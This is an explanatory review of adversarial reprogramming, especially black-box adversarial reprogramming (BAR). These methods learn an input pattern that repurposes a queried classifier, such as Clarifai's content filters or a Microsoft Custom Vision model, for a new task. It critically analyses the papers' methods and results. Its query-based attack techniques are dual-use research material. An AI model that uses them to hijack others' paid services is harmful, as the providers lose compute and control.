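# Black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR): repurposing machine learning APIs for new tasks

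## Adversarial reprogramming: giving a trained model a new task through its input

Black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR) is a way to make a trained machine learning model do a task its developers did not build it for. The user adds the same learned pattern to every input, sends the result to the model, and reads its outputs as answers to the new task. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, designed BAR for models that a user can query but cannot open or change.

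Most of the models in this literature are image classifiers, which take an image as a list of pixel values and return a confidence score for every label on a fixed list. The scores add up to one, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories such as tench, goldfish and ostrich.

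A neural network computes its scores using weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts these weights to reduce a loss, a single number that is large when the scores favor the wrong labels. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The same calculation also gives a gradient for each pixel of the input, and these pixel gradients are the ones that matter here.

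Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. Many companies instead offer their models through a prediction API, an online service that returns the model's output for each input a customer submits, often for a fee per query. Customers then have only black-box access, meaning they can see the model's outputs but not its weights. They therefore cannot adapt the model in the usual way, by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train its weights on examples of the new task.

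BAR grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, often with changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker with white-box access can find such changes by following the pixel gradients.

### The 2018 attack

An adversarial example makes a model give one wrong answer. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) pursues the harder goal of finding a single change that, when applied to every input, makes the model perform a different task correctly. The paper calls this adversarial reprogramming (AR) and the change an adversarial program. The attacker does not need to know the right answer for each future input, because the original model computes it.

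The simplest new task was counting squares. Each image was 36×36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The original model, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299×299 pixels and has no labels for numbers, so AR has to adapt both the inputs and the outputs.

The label mapping converts the model's original labels into answers for the new task. To count squares, Elsayed and colleagues arbitrarily paired the first ten ImageNet labels with the numbers one to ten, so that "tench" means one square, "white shark" means three and "ostrich" means ten.

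On the input side, the small image sits in the center of a large one and the adversarial program fills the border around it like a picture frame. The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

where W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel and color channel of the large image. M is a mask with the value 0 in the center and 1 in the border, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Because tanh(0) = 0, the program leaves the squares untouched. Elsewhere the tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range of the rescaled images on which the original model trained. The finished input is X_adv = X̃ + P, where X̃ is the small image padded out to full size. For counting squares, the frame contains about 264,000 adjustable numbers.

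To learn the frame, the attacker takes examples of the new task with known answers and minimizes

−log Pr(h(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

over W. Here y is the correct answer, h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and Pr is the confidence score the original model gives that label. For an image with three squares, the first term is small when the model is confident that it is looking at a white shark. The second term penalizes large values in W, with a strength set by λ, to reduce overfitting.

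To update W, the attacker computes the gradient of this loss by backpropagating through the original model. The model's weights never change, but the attacker must have them, so AR is a white-box method. (BAR estimates the gradient from queries instead.) Learning W also takes a lot of computation. To reprogram Inception V3, an ImageNet network, for counting, Elsayed and colleagues ran 100,000 updates with batches of 50 images on each of four processors, or 20 million image presentations. Afterwards, the attacker only has to add the stored frame to each image, submit it, and look up the label. The original model does the rest of the computing, which is why the paper lists theft of computing power first among the possible misuses.

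### Why a linear model will not do

It may seem odd that a fixed frame can change what a network computes. Elsayed and colleagues show with a short argument that in a linear model it cannot. Write the input as two parts, the new-task image x̃ and the program θ, and split the model's weights to match. The output is then

v_x · x̃ + v_θ · θ

The program appears only in the second term, which is the same number for every image. In the counting task, a frame could raise the score for "white shark", but by the same amount for two squares as for nine. The frame can push the model toward one answer for every image, but it cannot change v_x, the weights that process the squares.

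Reprogramming needs a model in which the program and the image interact. In neural networks, nonlinear units make this possible. A common type, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. A frame that lowers a ReLU's total input can switch it off for most images, which removes whatever the unit detected in the center of the image from the calculation. This reliance on nonlinearity distinguishes reprogramming from ordinary adversarial examples, which attackers can often find by treating the network as linear.

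### Results on six ImageNet networks

Elsayed and colleagues tested AR on six networks trained on ImageNet. Besides counting, the new tasks were classifying MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of ten kinds of object). They also tried MNIST digits with scrambled pixels and, as a control, attacked networks with the same six architectures but random weights. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would give about 10% on each task.

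| Original model | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Scrambled MNIST | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
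| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

These figures are from 2018 and are mainly of historical interest. Counting squares and reading digits are easy tasks, and on CIFAR-10, the only task with real photographs, AR did about as well as a simple fully connected network. But the digit and CIFAR-10 results come from test images that were not used to learn the program, so memorization cannot explain them.

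Elsayed and colleagues also made the program harder to see. In one version they shrank the frame. In another they limited how much the program could change each pixel, until it was almost invisible. In a third they scrambled the digit's pixels, reduced the strength of both the digit and the program, and added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Inception V3 still classified the digits, though less accurately.

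Adversarial training barely helped. This common defense adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. An Inception V3 network trained this way still reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST after reprogramming, practically the same as the ordinary version. The paper suggests this is likely because the defense prepares a model for small changes to images from the original task, while an adversarial program can be large and the attacker does not use those images.

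For images, many researchers now call adversarial reprogramming visual prompting and treat it as an efficient way to adapt a model. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025), a survey, groups it with the prompts that steer language models, since both transform the data and leave the model unchanged. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* that prompts learned on adversarially trained models lose accuracy on the new task but inherit some of the model's resistance to adversarial examples. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (2025) also reports this inherited resistance. Adversarial training can thus make reprogramming less accurate, but it can also make the reprogrammed model harder to attack, which a defender would not want.

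### The dispute over why it works

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that resemblance between the original and new data does not explain reprogramming. They used the scrambled digits to test whether the new task reuses the original model's learned ability to detect edges, strokes and shapes. Scrambling destroys every stroke and outline, yet accuracy stayed around 97%.

Untrained networks, however, did worse than trained ones in five of the six cases. If resemblance is irrelevant, random weights might have worked just as well, since a large random network already computes a rich variety of functions. Elsayed and colleagues took this as evidence that the original task matters, but they also raised the possibility that the random weights were badly scaled, which kept the learning procedure from working. The one exception, ResNet V2 50 at 93.3%, was already hard to reconcile with the idea that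 training is essential.

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, looked for the answer in the pixel gradients. They approximated the loss as a linear function of the program. For each example of the new task, the gradient shows which way each border pixel should change to bring the model closer to the desired label. Since one program must serve all examples, what counts is the average of these gradients, g. The best program in the approximation sets every border pixel to its extreme value in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loss then falls by

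‖g‖₁ = Σ |gⱼ|

the sum of the absolute values of g over all pixels. (This does not conflict with the argument about linear models. The approximation is linear in the program only, and the gradients still differ from image to image.)

This sum grows with the number of pixels the program can use and with the alignment of the gradients across examples. Zheng and colleagues measure alignment as the size of the average gradient divided by the average size of the individual gradients. It equals 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out completely. For example, gradients partly cancel if two-square images need a brighter pixel in some corner and three-square images need a darker one, because all the images share a single frame.

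Zheng and colleagues tried 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. Networks trained on ImageNet did well on easy tasks, with EfficientNet reaching 98.1% on handwritten Chinese digits and 90.6% on MNIST. A small network trained to read Chinese digits reached only 19.1% when reprogrammed to read MNIST digits, although this looked like the easiest combination. AlexNet, a larger network, reached only 21.8% after the same training, so size alone doesn't explain the poor result. They suggest that reprogramming works best when the original model computes a complicated function and the new task is simple, as was the case for all four of their results above 90%.

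Program size had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than alignment. Cutting the outer width of the frame from 224 to 64 pixels lowered AlexNet's MNIST accuracy from 90.1% to 76.5%. Alignment measured after reprogramming had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, but alignment measured beforehand had no significant correlation with it. The small Chinese-digit network started with the highest alignment of all 14 cases, 92.8%, and ended at 4.8%. Zheng and colleagues say this is because a model tends to put all the bare, padded images into one or a few classes at first, so the early gradients carry little information.

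Englert and Lazić (2022) criticize this in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*. They argue that high alignment after successful reprogramming is unsurprising, and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. They seem right. Zheng and colleagues describe successful reprogramming well, but their account does not yet help someone choose between two models before learning a program for each. The linear approximation is also most reliable for small changes to the input, whereas these programs use the full range of pixel values.

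### Can an untrained network be reprogrammed?

Englert and Lazić went back to the untrained networks and started with a proof. They consider a network with one layer of ReLU units and random weights:

N(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(wⱼ · x, 0)

The new task has two classes, each with a template made of plus and minus values. The two templates are exact opposites. Each example is a copy of its class's template in which each entry flips with probability 1/2 − τ, so a smaller τ makes the task harder. The setup is a crude model of MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

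The proof constructs the adversarial program directly. Some ReLU units happen to push the output toward the correct class, and the rest push it away. Englert and Lazić choose a program that adds nothing to the input of the helpful units and a large negative number to the input of the unhelpful ones, so that the unhelpful ones mostly output zero. This requires solving one linear equation per unit, with one unknown per input value. The theorem's main condition is that the network has no more units than inputs, which ensures that a solution exists when the weights are random. The scale of the data and the difficulty of the task must also not grow too fast as the network grows. Under these conditions, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100% for large enough inputs.

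A second theorem shows that training can make a network harder to reprogram. If the same kind of network trains indefinitely on data whose two classes are very cleanly separated, each of its units either aligns with one of two directions or shrinks to zero. For a large set of new tasks, every possible program then does little better than guessing. The theorem applies only when the attacker fixes the label mapping in advance, not when the attacker may swap the two labels after seeing the task.

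Both theorems concern shallow networks and artificial data, and the first shows that a good program exists but not that gradient methods would find it. The experiments are therefore more persuasive for practical purposes. Englert and Lazić noticed that, in standard software, batch normalization does almost nothing in an untrained network. This component shifts and rescales the numbers passing through a network using a stored mean and variance, which start at 0 and 1. Englert and Lazić fed each random network one batch of 50 images of pure noise, stored the resulting means and variances, and froze the whole network.

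They then learned programs for MNIST on six architectures. The best results came from blending the digit with the program over the whole image, with the digit making up about 4.6% of the mixture, instead of surrounding the digit with a frame. EfficientNet-B0 reached 91.8%, three others reached between 90% and 91.1%, ResNet-50V2 reached 88.8%, and ResNet-152V2 reached 72.0%. An untrained ResNet-152V2 had scored 10.3% in 2018. The two results are not perfectly comparable because both the normalization and the method of combining image and program changed. But the improvement supports the 2018 explanation that much of the failure came from badly scaled networks. Training still seems to help, since trained networks had reached 95.0–97.5% on the same digits.

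Later research has also found that the quality of the original model matters. In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) consider Englert and Lazić's conditions too restrictive to explain the technique in general. They use a theory in which very wide networks behave like a simpler, better understood statistical method, and show that, under further assumptions, the same property of the original model lowers the loss on both the original and the new task. They acknowledge that one of those assumptions cannot be checked in practice. Their predictions held for two types of network but not a third. With a learned frame, none of their reprogrammed networks got much above 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so those runs provide little evidence about successful reprogramming.

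Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, instead analyze the input change and the label mapping, which the user controls. They prove that the error left over with unlimited data has exactly two sources. The original model may give the same label to inputs from different classes in the new task, in which case no label mapping can separate them. Or the labels may carry enough information, but the label mappings the user considers are too limited to use it.

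They illustrate this with networks trained to read upright digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit lying on its side was odd or even. The user could choose one of four rotations and any assignment of the ten digit labels to "odd" and "even". Error rates fell below 1% with the trained networks but stayed at 44% and 51%, near chance, with untrained ones. This is compatible with Englert and Lazić's result, because four rotations and 1,024 label assignments give only 4,096 options, while a program for a 224×224 image has about 150,000 adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, a program can apparently make up for missing training, at least on a task as easy as MNIST.

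## How BAR learns an adversarial program from queries alone

To learn a program through a prediction API, Tsai and colleagues kept the 2018 frame but replaced the exact gradient with an estimate based on the model's confidence scores. They also changed the label mapping and the loss.

One of their new tasks is to tell people with autism from people without it. Each person's brain scan becomes a 200×200 image that shows how strongly the activity of different brain regions correlates. To learn a program for an ImageNet classifier, the user fills W with random numbers and then repeats these steps:

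1. Take a batch of 20 training images and place each one in the center of an empty 299×299 image.
2. Compute the program from W and add it to each image.
3. Submit the finished images to the original model and record its scores.
4. Use the label mapping to turn these into scores for "autism" and "no autism".
5. Compute the loss from the new scores and the known answers.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with q slightly altered copies of W, and estimate the gradient from the changes in the loss.
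7. Multiply the estimated gradient by a step size and subtract it from W.

The original model only scores images, and the user's computer does everything else. BAR minimizes a function using only the function's values, which is called zeroth-order optimization. TechTalks' *How to trick deep learning algorithms into doing new things* (2020) adds that the technique is not limited to neural networks. In principle, the original model could be any classifier that returns scores, as long as it is not linear.

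### Several original labels for each new one

Elsayed and colleagues had already allowed for several ImageNet labels per new label, but used only one in their experiments. BAR uses groups of labels and averages their scores. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead stand for autism, then

h_autism = (F_tench + F_goldfish + F_hammerhead) / 3

where F is the original model's score for each label. Scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06, for example, give "autism" a score of 0.16. A second group of labels gives the score for "no autism", and the higher score decides. No original label can belong to two groups, so the new task cannot have more classes than the original one, a limit that Chen (2022), in *Model Reprogramming*, states for this kind of mapping.

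Tsai and colleagues used five ImageNet labels per class for autism and ten per class for their other two main tasks, grading diabetic eye disease and identifying types of skin lesion. Accuracy rose as they added labels. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, also found that groups work better than single labels, but they took the highest score in each group instead of the average. This made learning faster. It also lets the user read the answer from the model's top label alone once the program is ready, whereas BAR needs the scores of all the labels in the groups to compute its averages.

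The user can fill the groups at random or by frequency. For frequency-based mapping, the user submits the training images before learning a program and counts how often the model predicts each label for each new class. If the model predicts "tench" for many of the autism images, the user assigns "tench" to autism, then continues with the next most frequent labels until every group is full. With ResNet 50, an ImageNet network, frequency-based mapping improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over random mapping for both AR and BAR, and the loss fell faster. However, it requires one extra query per training image, so Tsai and colleagues used random mapping to reprogram Clarifai's commercial services.

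Later research suggests that BAR still discards much of the information in the scores. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024) criticizes one-to-one label mappings because an original label may be partial evidence for several new ones. It replaces them with a table of probabilities linking every original label to every new one. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using all 1,000 scores, and it does not learn a program. It computes the average list of scores for each new class and how the scores vary together within classes. From these it derives a weighted sum of all the scores that best separates the classes.

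The comparison covers 12 image datasets and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With a learned frame, average accuracy was 27.2% for random one-to-one mapping, 37.2% for frequency-based mapping and 45.3% for the Bayesian method. Using all the model's scores without a learned frame gave 68.6%. The older methods used exact gradients, so BAR would probably have done no better with those mappings. The new method was less accurate than all the older ones on only one dataset, house numbers, which suggests that the model's scores for the unaltered images carried too little information there.

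The newer method is a serious challenge to BAR because it needs one query per training image, while BAR needs many, and both work with black-box access. For a service that returns a long list of scores, the better mapping is worth trying first. The advantage is probably smaller for services with few labels, such as the Clarifai services, which had two and five.

### The focal loss

For a training image whose correct class is j, BAR's loss is

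−ω_j · (1 − h_j)^γ · log h_j

where h_j is the score for the correct class after label mapping. Without the first two factors, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log h_j. The weight ω_j is 1 divided by the number of training images in class j, which keeps a large class from dominating. The middle factor, with γ = 2, shrinks the loss for images that the model already classifies confidently.

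BAR takes this focal loss from Lin, Goyal and colleagues' *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017). Their detectors examined 10,000 to 100,000 candidate locations in each image, only a few of which contained an object. Each easy background location added a little to the loss, and together they outweighed the rare objects. With γ = 2, focal loss divides the cross-entropy loss by 100 for an example with a score of 0.9, but by at most four for an example with a score below 0.5.

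Tsai and colleagues report that the focal loss raised BAR's accuracy by 3 to 5 points over cross-entropy but made little difference to AR. They explain the gain by comparing the embedded image to an object and the program to its background. The comparison is loose because every example in BAR contains both an embedded image and the program, whereas in object detection, object and background locations are separate examples, so the loss can give more weight to one kind than to the other. Unequal class sizes do not explain the gain either, since the autism data contain 503 people with autism and 531 without, and Tsai and colleagues balanced the classes in the skin-lesion training data.

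The measured improvement may well be real, but the averaging in the label mapping makes it even harder to explain. The original scores add up to one, so the average over a group of five labels is at most 0.2, and (1 − h_j)² is at least 0.64. With ten labels per group, it is at least 0.81. The focal loss would then treat easy and hard images almost alike, unless the experiments rescaled the averages before computing it.

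### Estimating the gradient

To find out which way is uphill without seeing the landscape, one can take a small step in some direction and measure the change in height. BAR does this with the loss. Let f(W) be the loss on the current batch, and let U_j be a random direction, meaning a list of random numbers as long as W, scaled so that its total length is 1. Each direction gives the estimate

g_j = b · [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)] / β · U_j

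The step has a small length β, and the fraction is the slope of the loss in direction U_j. Multiplying the slope by U_j gives a vector along that line pointing toward higher loss, and b scales its length. BAR averages these vectors over q random directions and moves W in the opposite direction.

For example, the function f = w₁² + w₂² has the value 5 and the true gradient (2, 4) at the point (1, 2). Let b = 2 and β = 0.01.

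| Direction U | f after the step | Slope | Estimate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0441 | 4.41 | (5.292, 7.056) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 4.9921 | −0.79 | (−1.264, 0.948) |
| Average | | | (2.014, 4.002) |

The average of the two estimates is almost exactly right, though neither is good by itself. This works because the two directions in this example are perpendicular and so cover the whole plane. Two directions drawn at random would usually overlap and give a worse result.

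BAR estimates the gradient from far fewer random directions than a real program has parameters. A 299×299 input contains 268,203 values across three color channels, and the 200×200 brain image covers 120,000 of them. That leaves about 148,000 adjustable values, and Tsai and colleagues used q = 25 random directions for the autism task. In so many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/148,000), or 0.013, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees.

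Such an estimate is still useful because its random errors partly cancel over many updates, while the small component along the true gradient adds up. Progress is slow, however. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that defends zeroth-order optimization, gives the variance of the estimate as proportional to d/(mn), where d is the number of parameters, m the number of examples in the batch and n the number of directions (BAR's q). The number of queries grows with mn, so a user can make the estimate more accurate only by paying for more queries. Testing every parameter separately would give a nearly exact gradient, but for the autism program each update would take about 148,000 queries per image.

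Liu and colleagues count BAR among the technique's early successes, which they attribute partly to the modest number of dimensions. An image has few dimensions compared with the number of weights in a large model. In BAR's own tests, accuracy was low with q = 15 directions, then rose with q and leveled off. Tsai and colleagues chose 25 directions for autism, 55 for eye disease and 65 for skin lesions.

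They set b equal to d, the number of input values, because the slope along one random direction, multiplied by that direction, averages only 1/d of the gradient. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) used the same estimator to find adversarial examples in *AutoZOOM*, but recommend b = q. Their analysis shows that this keeps the expected error much smaller when d is large, although the estimate is then too short on average. BAR's update multiplies the estimate by a step size anyway, so the choice of b changes only how far W moves, not in which direction.

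The choice of β, which Tsai and colleagues set to 0.01, could cause more trouble in practice. A step of that length, spread over all the entries of W, changes a typical entry by about 0.00002. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores pixels in steps of about 0.008 on the same scale, so a service that accepts only such files would lose most of the change to rounding. The paper's algorithm listing omits β and adds all of U_j, which would make the changes 100 times larger but still smaller than one pixel step. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

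### Counting the queries

For every image in a batch, BAR needs one query with the current program and one with each of the q altered programs. The total is therefore

number of updates × batch size × (q + 1)

For the autism task on commercial services, Tsai and colleagues had 930 training images. With q = 10, one pass through them takes 930 × (10 + 1) = 10,230 queries, which is the number they report for a traffic-sign classifier on Microsoft's Custom Vision service. The counts they report for other values of q, 1,860 for q = 1 and 5,580 for q = 5, also equal one pass.

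One pass in batches of 20 allows only about 47 updates and, at q = 10, about 470 random directions. However long the program is, the final W is its random starting point plus some combination of those directions. Some runs on Clarifai's services were even shorter. With q = 15, a full pass would have taken 14,880 queries, but Tsai and colleagues report about 12,800 for one service and 11,900 for the other.

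Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* that even after the program is learned, every prediction takes another call to the API, so the user keeps paying and depends on a connection to the service. If the provider replaces the model, the user may also have to learn a new program, since the old one was fitted to the old model's responses.

### Learning without confidence scores

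BAR would not work as described on a service that returns only the top label. The small steps in W rarely change that label, so the loss would almost always be the same before and after a step, making the estimated slope zero. With confidence scores, the user can detect even a shift from 0.160 to 0.161. Tu and colleagues note that attackers who see only the top label can still find adversarial examples, but need more queries.

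Reprogramming can also work with labels alone. Before BAR, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) repurposed text classifiers this way in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*. Numbers cannot simply be added to words, so their adversarial program replaces each word or character of the new text with one from the original model's vocabulary, chosen based on that item and its neighbors. In one example, the original model sorted questions by type and the new task was to guess the origin of surnames. The program turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string that included "world" and "city". The model classified this as a question about a location, which was the label assigned to Scottish names.

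For black-box access, they assumed that the attacker knows the model's vocabulary but sees only the labels it returns. Their program therefore chooses replacements at random, according to probabilities that the attacker adjusts. A text s that leads to the correct label earns a reward r of +1, and any other text earns −1. The attacker then applies REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates the gradient of the expected reward as the average of

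r · ∇ log π(s | t)

Here π(s | t) is the probability that the program turns the new text t into s. Following this gradient makes successful replacements more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The attacker can compute it without the original model's weights, because π is part of the program. The program produces quite different texts, so the returned labels vary enough to learn from, unlike the labels for BAR's nearly identical images.

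Neekhara and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model, original task and new task. Accuracy with black-box access ranged from 68.6% to 95.0%. White-box access was more accurate in every case, by 1.75 to almost 27 percentage points. The black-box version also needed careful tuning.

This work appeared at a conference in 2019, the year before BAR. Tsai and colleagues wrongly describe it as assuming white-box access. They also call BAR the first method to extend transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model for a new task, to black-box models. That claim is too broad, because Neekhara and colleagues had already reprogrammed models they could only query, and with less information from each answer. BAR's new contributions were black-box reprogramming of image classifiers with estimated gradients and a demonstration on commercial services.

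## What BAR achieved, and how it performs on newer models

Tsai and colleagues tested BAR on medical images because labeled examples are scarce and expensive in medicine. They started with ImageNet networks on their own computers and gave BAR only the networks' scores. Since they also had the weights, they could compare BAR with AR, fine-tuning, and training the same network from scratch. They then tried BAR on commercial services.

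For autism, they split the 1,034 people into ten groups and tested a program on each group after learning it from the other nine. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4, they used 5,400 photographs of retinas and held back 2,400 for testing. For skin lesions, they shrank photographs of seven types of lesion to 64×64 pixels and used 7,800 for training and 780 for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

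| New task | Original model | From scratch | Fine-tuning | AR | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ResNet 50 | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
| Autism | Inception V3 | 50.20 | 52.10 | 72.30 | 70.10 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Retinopathy | Inception V3 | 72.10 | 74.20 | 76.42 | 74.33 |
| Retinopathy | DenseNet 121 | 67.22 | 71.29 | 75.22 | 72.33 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |
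| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | 70.91 | 68.63 | 82.01 | 80.20 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet 121 | 70.22 | 68.88 | 80.76 | 78.33 |

BAR stayed within 3 percentage points of AR in every row, which is a good result given that its gradient estimates are almost perpendicular to the true gradient. It is also the most convincing result in the paper, because both methods used the same kind of program, label mapping and loss.

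BAR also beat the best earlier method for classifying autism, which had reached 69.40% accuracy, by 0.93 percentage points. But with 1,034 people, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

### Was fine-tuning a fair opponent?

Tsai and colleagues also claim that BAR beats fine-tuning by a significant margin. On the autism task the margin is more than 17 points, but fine-tuning barely did better than always answering "no autism", which would be right 51.4% of the time. Two earlier methods had reached 65.40% and 69.40% accuracy on brain scans from the same database, so the scans contain learnable information that this version of fine-tuning failed to pick up.

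The training settings may be the cause. Tsai and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00001, and the same 50 passes through the data for every network and task. They even used this learning rate to train networks from scratch, although random weights usually need much larger updates. They also turned off data augmentation, a standard way to expand a small dataset with flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of its images. Turning it off for every method was even-handed, but someone fine-tuning a network on a few thousand photographs would normally use it.

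The skin-lesion results look suspicious too. Fine-tuning Inception V3 and DenseNet 121 gave lower accuracy than training them from scratch, so starting from the ImageNet weights apparently lowered accuracy. About 70% of the images in the full dataset are of one class. Tsai and colleagues balanced the training images, but if the test images kept the original mix, both fine-tuned networks did only about as well as always guessing the most common lesion. BAR's 78–82% would still be well above that.

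On the retinopathy task, BAR was more accurate than fine-tuning by 2.7 percentage points with ResNet 50, 1.0 with DenseNet 121 and 0.1 with Inception V3. Each accuracy has a standard error of almost one point, so only the ResNet 50 difference is worth much attention.

These retinopathy scores are also hard to judge in absolute terms. The photographs came from a Kaggle competition. *Untangling Computer-Aided Diagnostic System for Screening Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 25,811 of the 35,131 images in the competition's training set show no retinopathy, so always answering "grade 0" would be right 73.5% of the time. Tsai and colleagues do not report the mix of grades in their own sample of 5,400. If the mix was the same as in the training set, several of the networks in the table learned nothing useful, but if they balanced the grades, the same scores would be strong.

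Some of the accuracy figures for the autism task also seem inconsistent with the reported sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with autism whom the model recognizes, and specificity is the share of people without autism whom it correctly identifies as not having it. In any single test, accuracy must lie between the two. For the fine-tuned ResNet 50, however, Tsai and colleagues report an accuracy of 52.88%, which is below both the sensitivity of 54.13% and the specificity of 54.70%. Accuracy also falls outside the range in three of their other seven rows. Averaging over ten groups with different shares of autistic people could explain gaps of this size, but Tsai and colleagues do not discuss them.

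BAR's autism classifier is too inaccurate to be useful in a clinic. With ResNet 50, it had a sensitivity of 69.94% and a specificity of 72.71%. Tsai and colleagues put the prevalence of autism at about 1%, so among 1,000 randomly chosen people, the classifier would flag about 7 of the 10 who have autism and about 270 of the 990 who do not.

### The commercial services

Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed two services from Clarifai, an image recognition company. One sorts images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content, such as gore and drugs. The other only decides whether an image is safe for work. They also used Microsoft's Custom Vision, which trains a model on labeled images that customers upload. They had it train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign and then reprogrammed that classifier.

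| Original task | New task | q | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for work (Clarifai) | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.04 | $14.24 |
| Safe for work (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Moderation (Clarifai) | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14 | $13.52 |
| Moderation (Clarifai) | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Moderation (Clarifai) | Retinopathy | 15 | 15,200 | 71.03 | $18.24 |
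| Moderation (Clarifai) | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
| Traffic signs (Microsoft) | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

The last accuracy is uncertain, since the text of the paper gives it as 69.15%. The paper also claims that reprogramming the Clarifai and Microsoft services for autism cost less than $24, which is true of each service separately. The best moderation run and the best Microsoft run cost $43.50 together.

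The autism runs used only about 104 test cases, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points. An accuracy of 67.32% is clearly better than guessing, so a content filter was reprogrammed to sort brain scans to some extent. The differences between the two Clarifai services, and between 15 and 25 random directions, are too small to establish which works better, since they amount to about two test cases. The rise from 48.15% to 67.80% at Microsoft amounts to about 20 cases and is much harder to explain by chance. The retinopathy runs had more test images, but their class mix is also unclear, and 72.75% is just below the 73.5% that always answering "grade 0" would score on the full Kaggle set.

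The Microsoft experiment shows that BAR can work on a model whose weights are hidden, but it is an odd example of when a customer would need BAR. Anyone who can upload images of traffic signs to Custom Vision can upload brain scans instead and have Microsoft train a model for the actual task. Tsai and colleagues did not compare BAR with this simpler option.

### A separate prompt for each image

Researchers with competing methods ran the next tests. *BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) replaced BAR's fixed frame with a small neural network that produces a different pattern, or prompt, for each image. A publicly available image model first summarizes the image, and the small network turns the summary into a prompt as large as the image. The user then adds this prompt to the image and submits the result.

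The user then has to learn the small network's weights, φ, instead of the pixels of a frame. BlackVIP estimates each gradient by taking a step in one random direction Δ and an equal step the opposite way:

[L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / 2c · Δ⁻¹

Here L is the loss, c is the step size, and Δ⁻¹ is the list of reciprocals of Δ's entries. Each estimate takes two queries per image, while BAR needs q + 1. BlackVIP also carries over part of the previous update, which smooths out some of the noise. It has about 9,000 trainable parameters, compared with 37,000 for BAR in the same experiments.

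The original model was CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a written description. Users can name the new classes in words, so CLIP needs no label mapping and can attempt a new task without reprogramming. BAR therefore helps only if it improves on CLIP's unaided performance.

CLIP's average accuracy on 14 datasets was 57.6% unaided, 61.4% with BAR and 64.0% with BlackVIP, with both methods trained on 16 images per class. BAR raised accuracy on six of the datasets and BlackVIP on 13. About nine-tenths of BAR's total gain came from two datasets, satellite images (47.9% to 77.2%) and house numbers (18.1% to 34.9%). On the other 12, BAR gained less than half a point on average. BAR lowered accuracy on the satellite images from 37.5% to 26.9% when CLIP used a ResNet 50 instead of a transformer.

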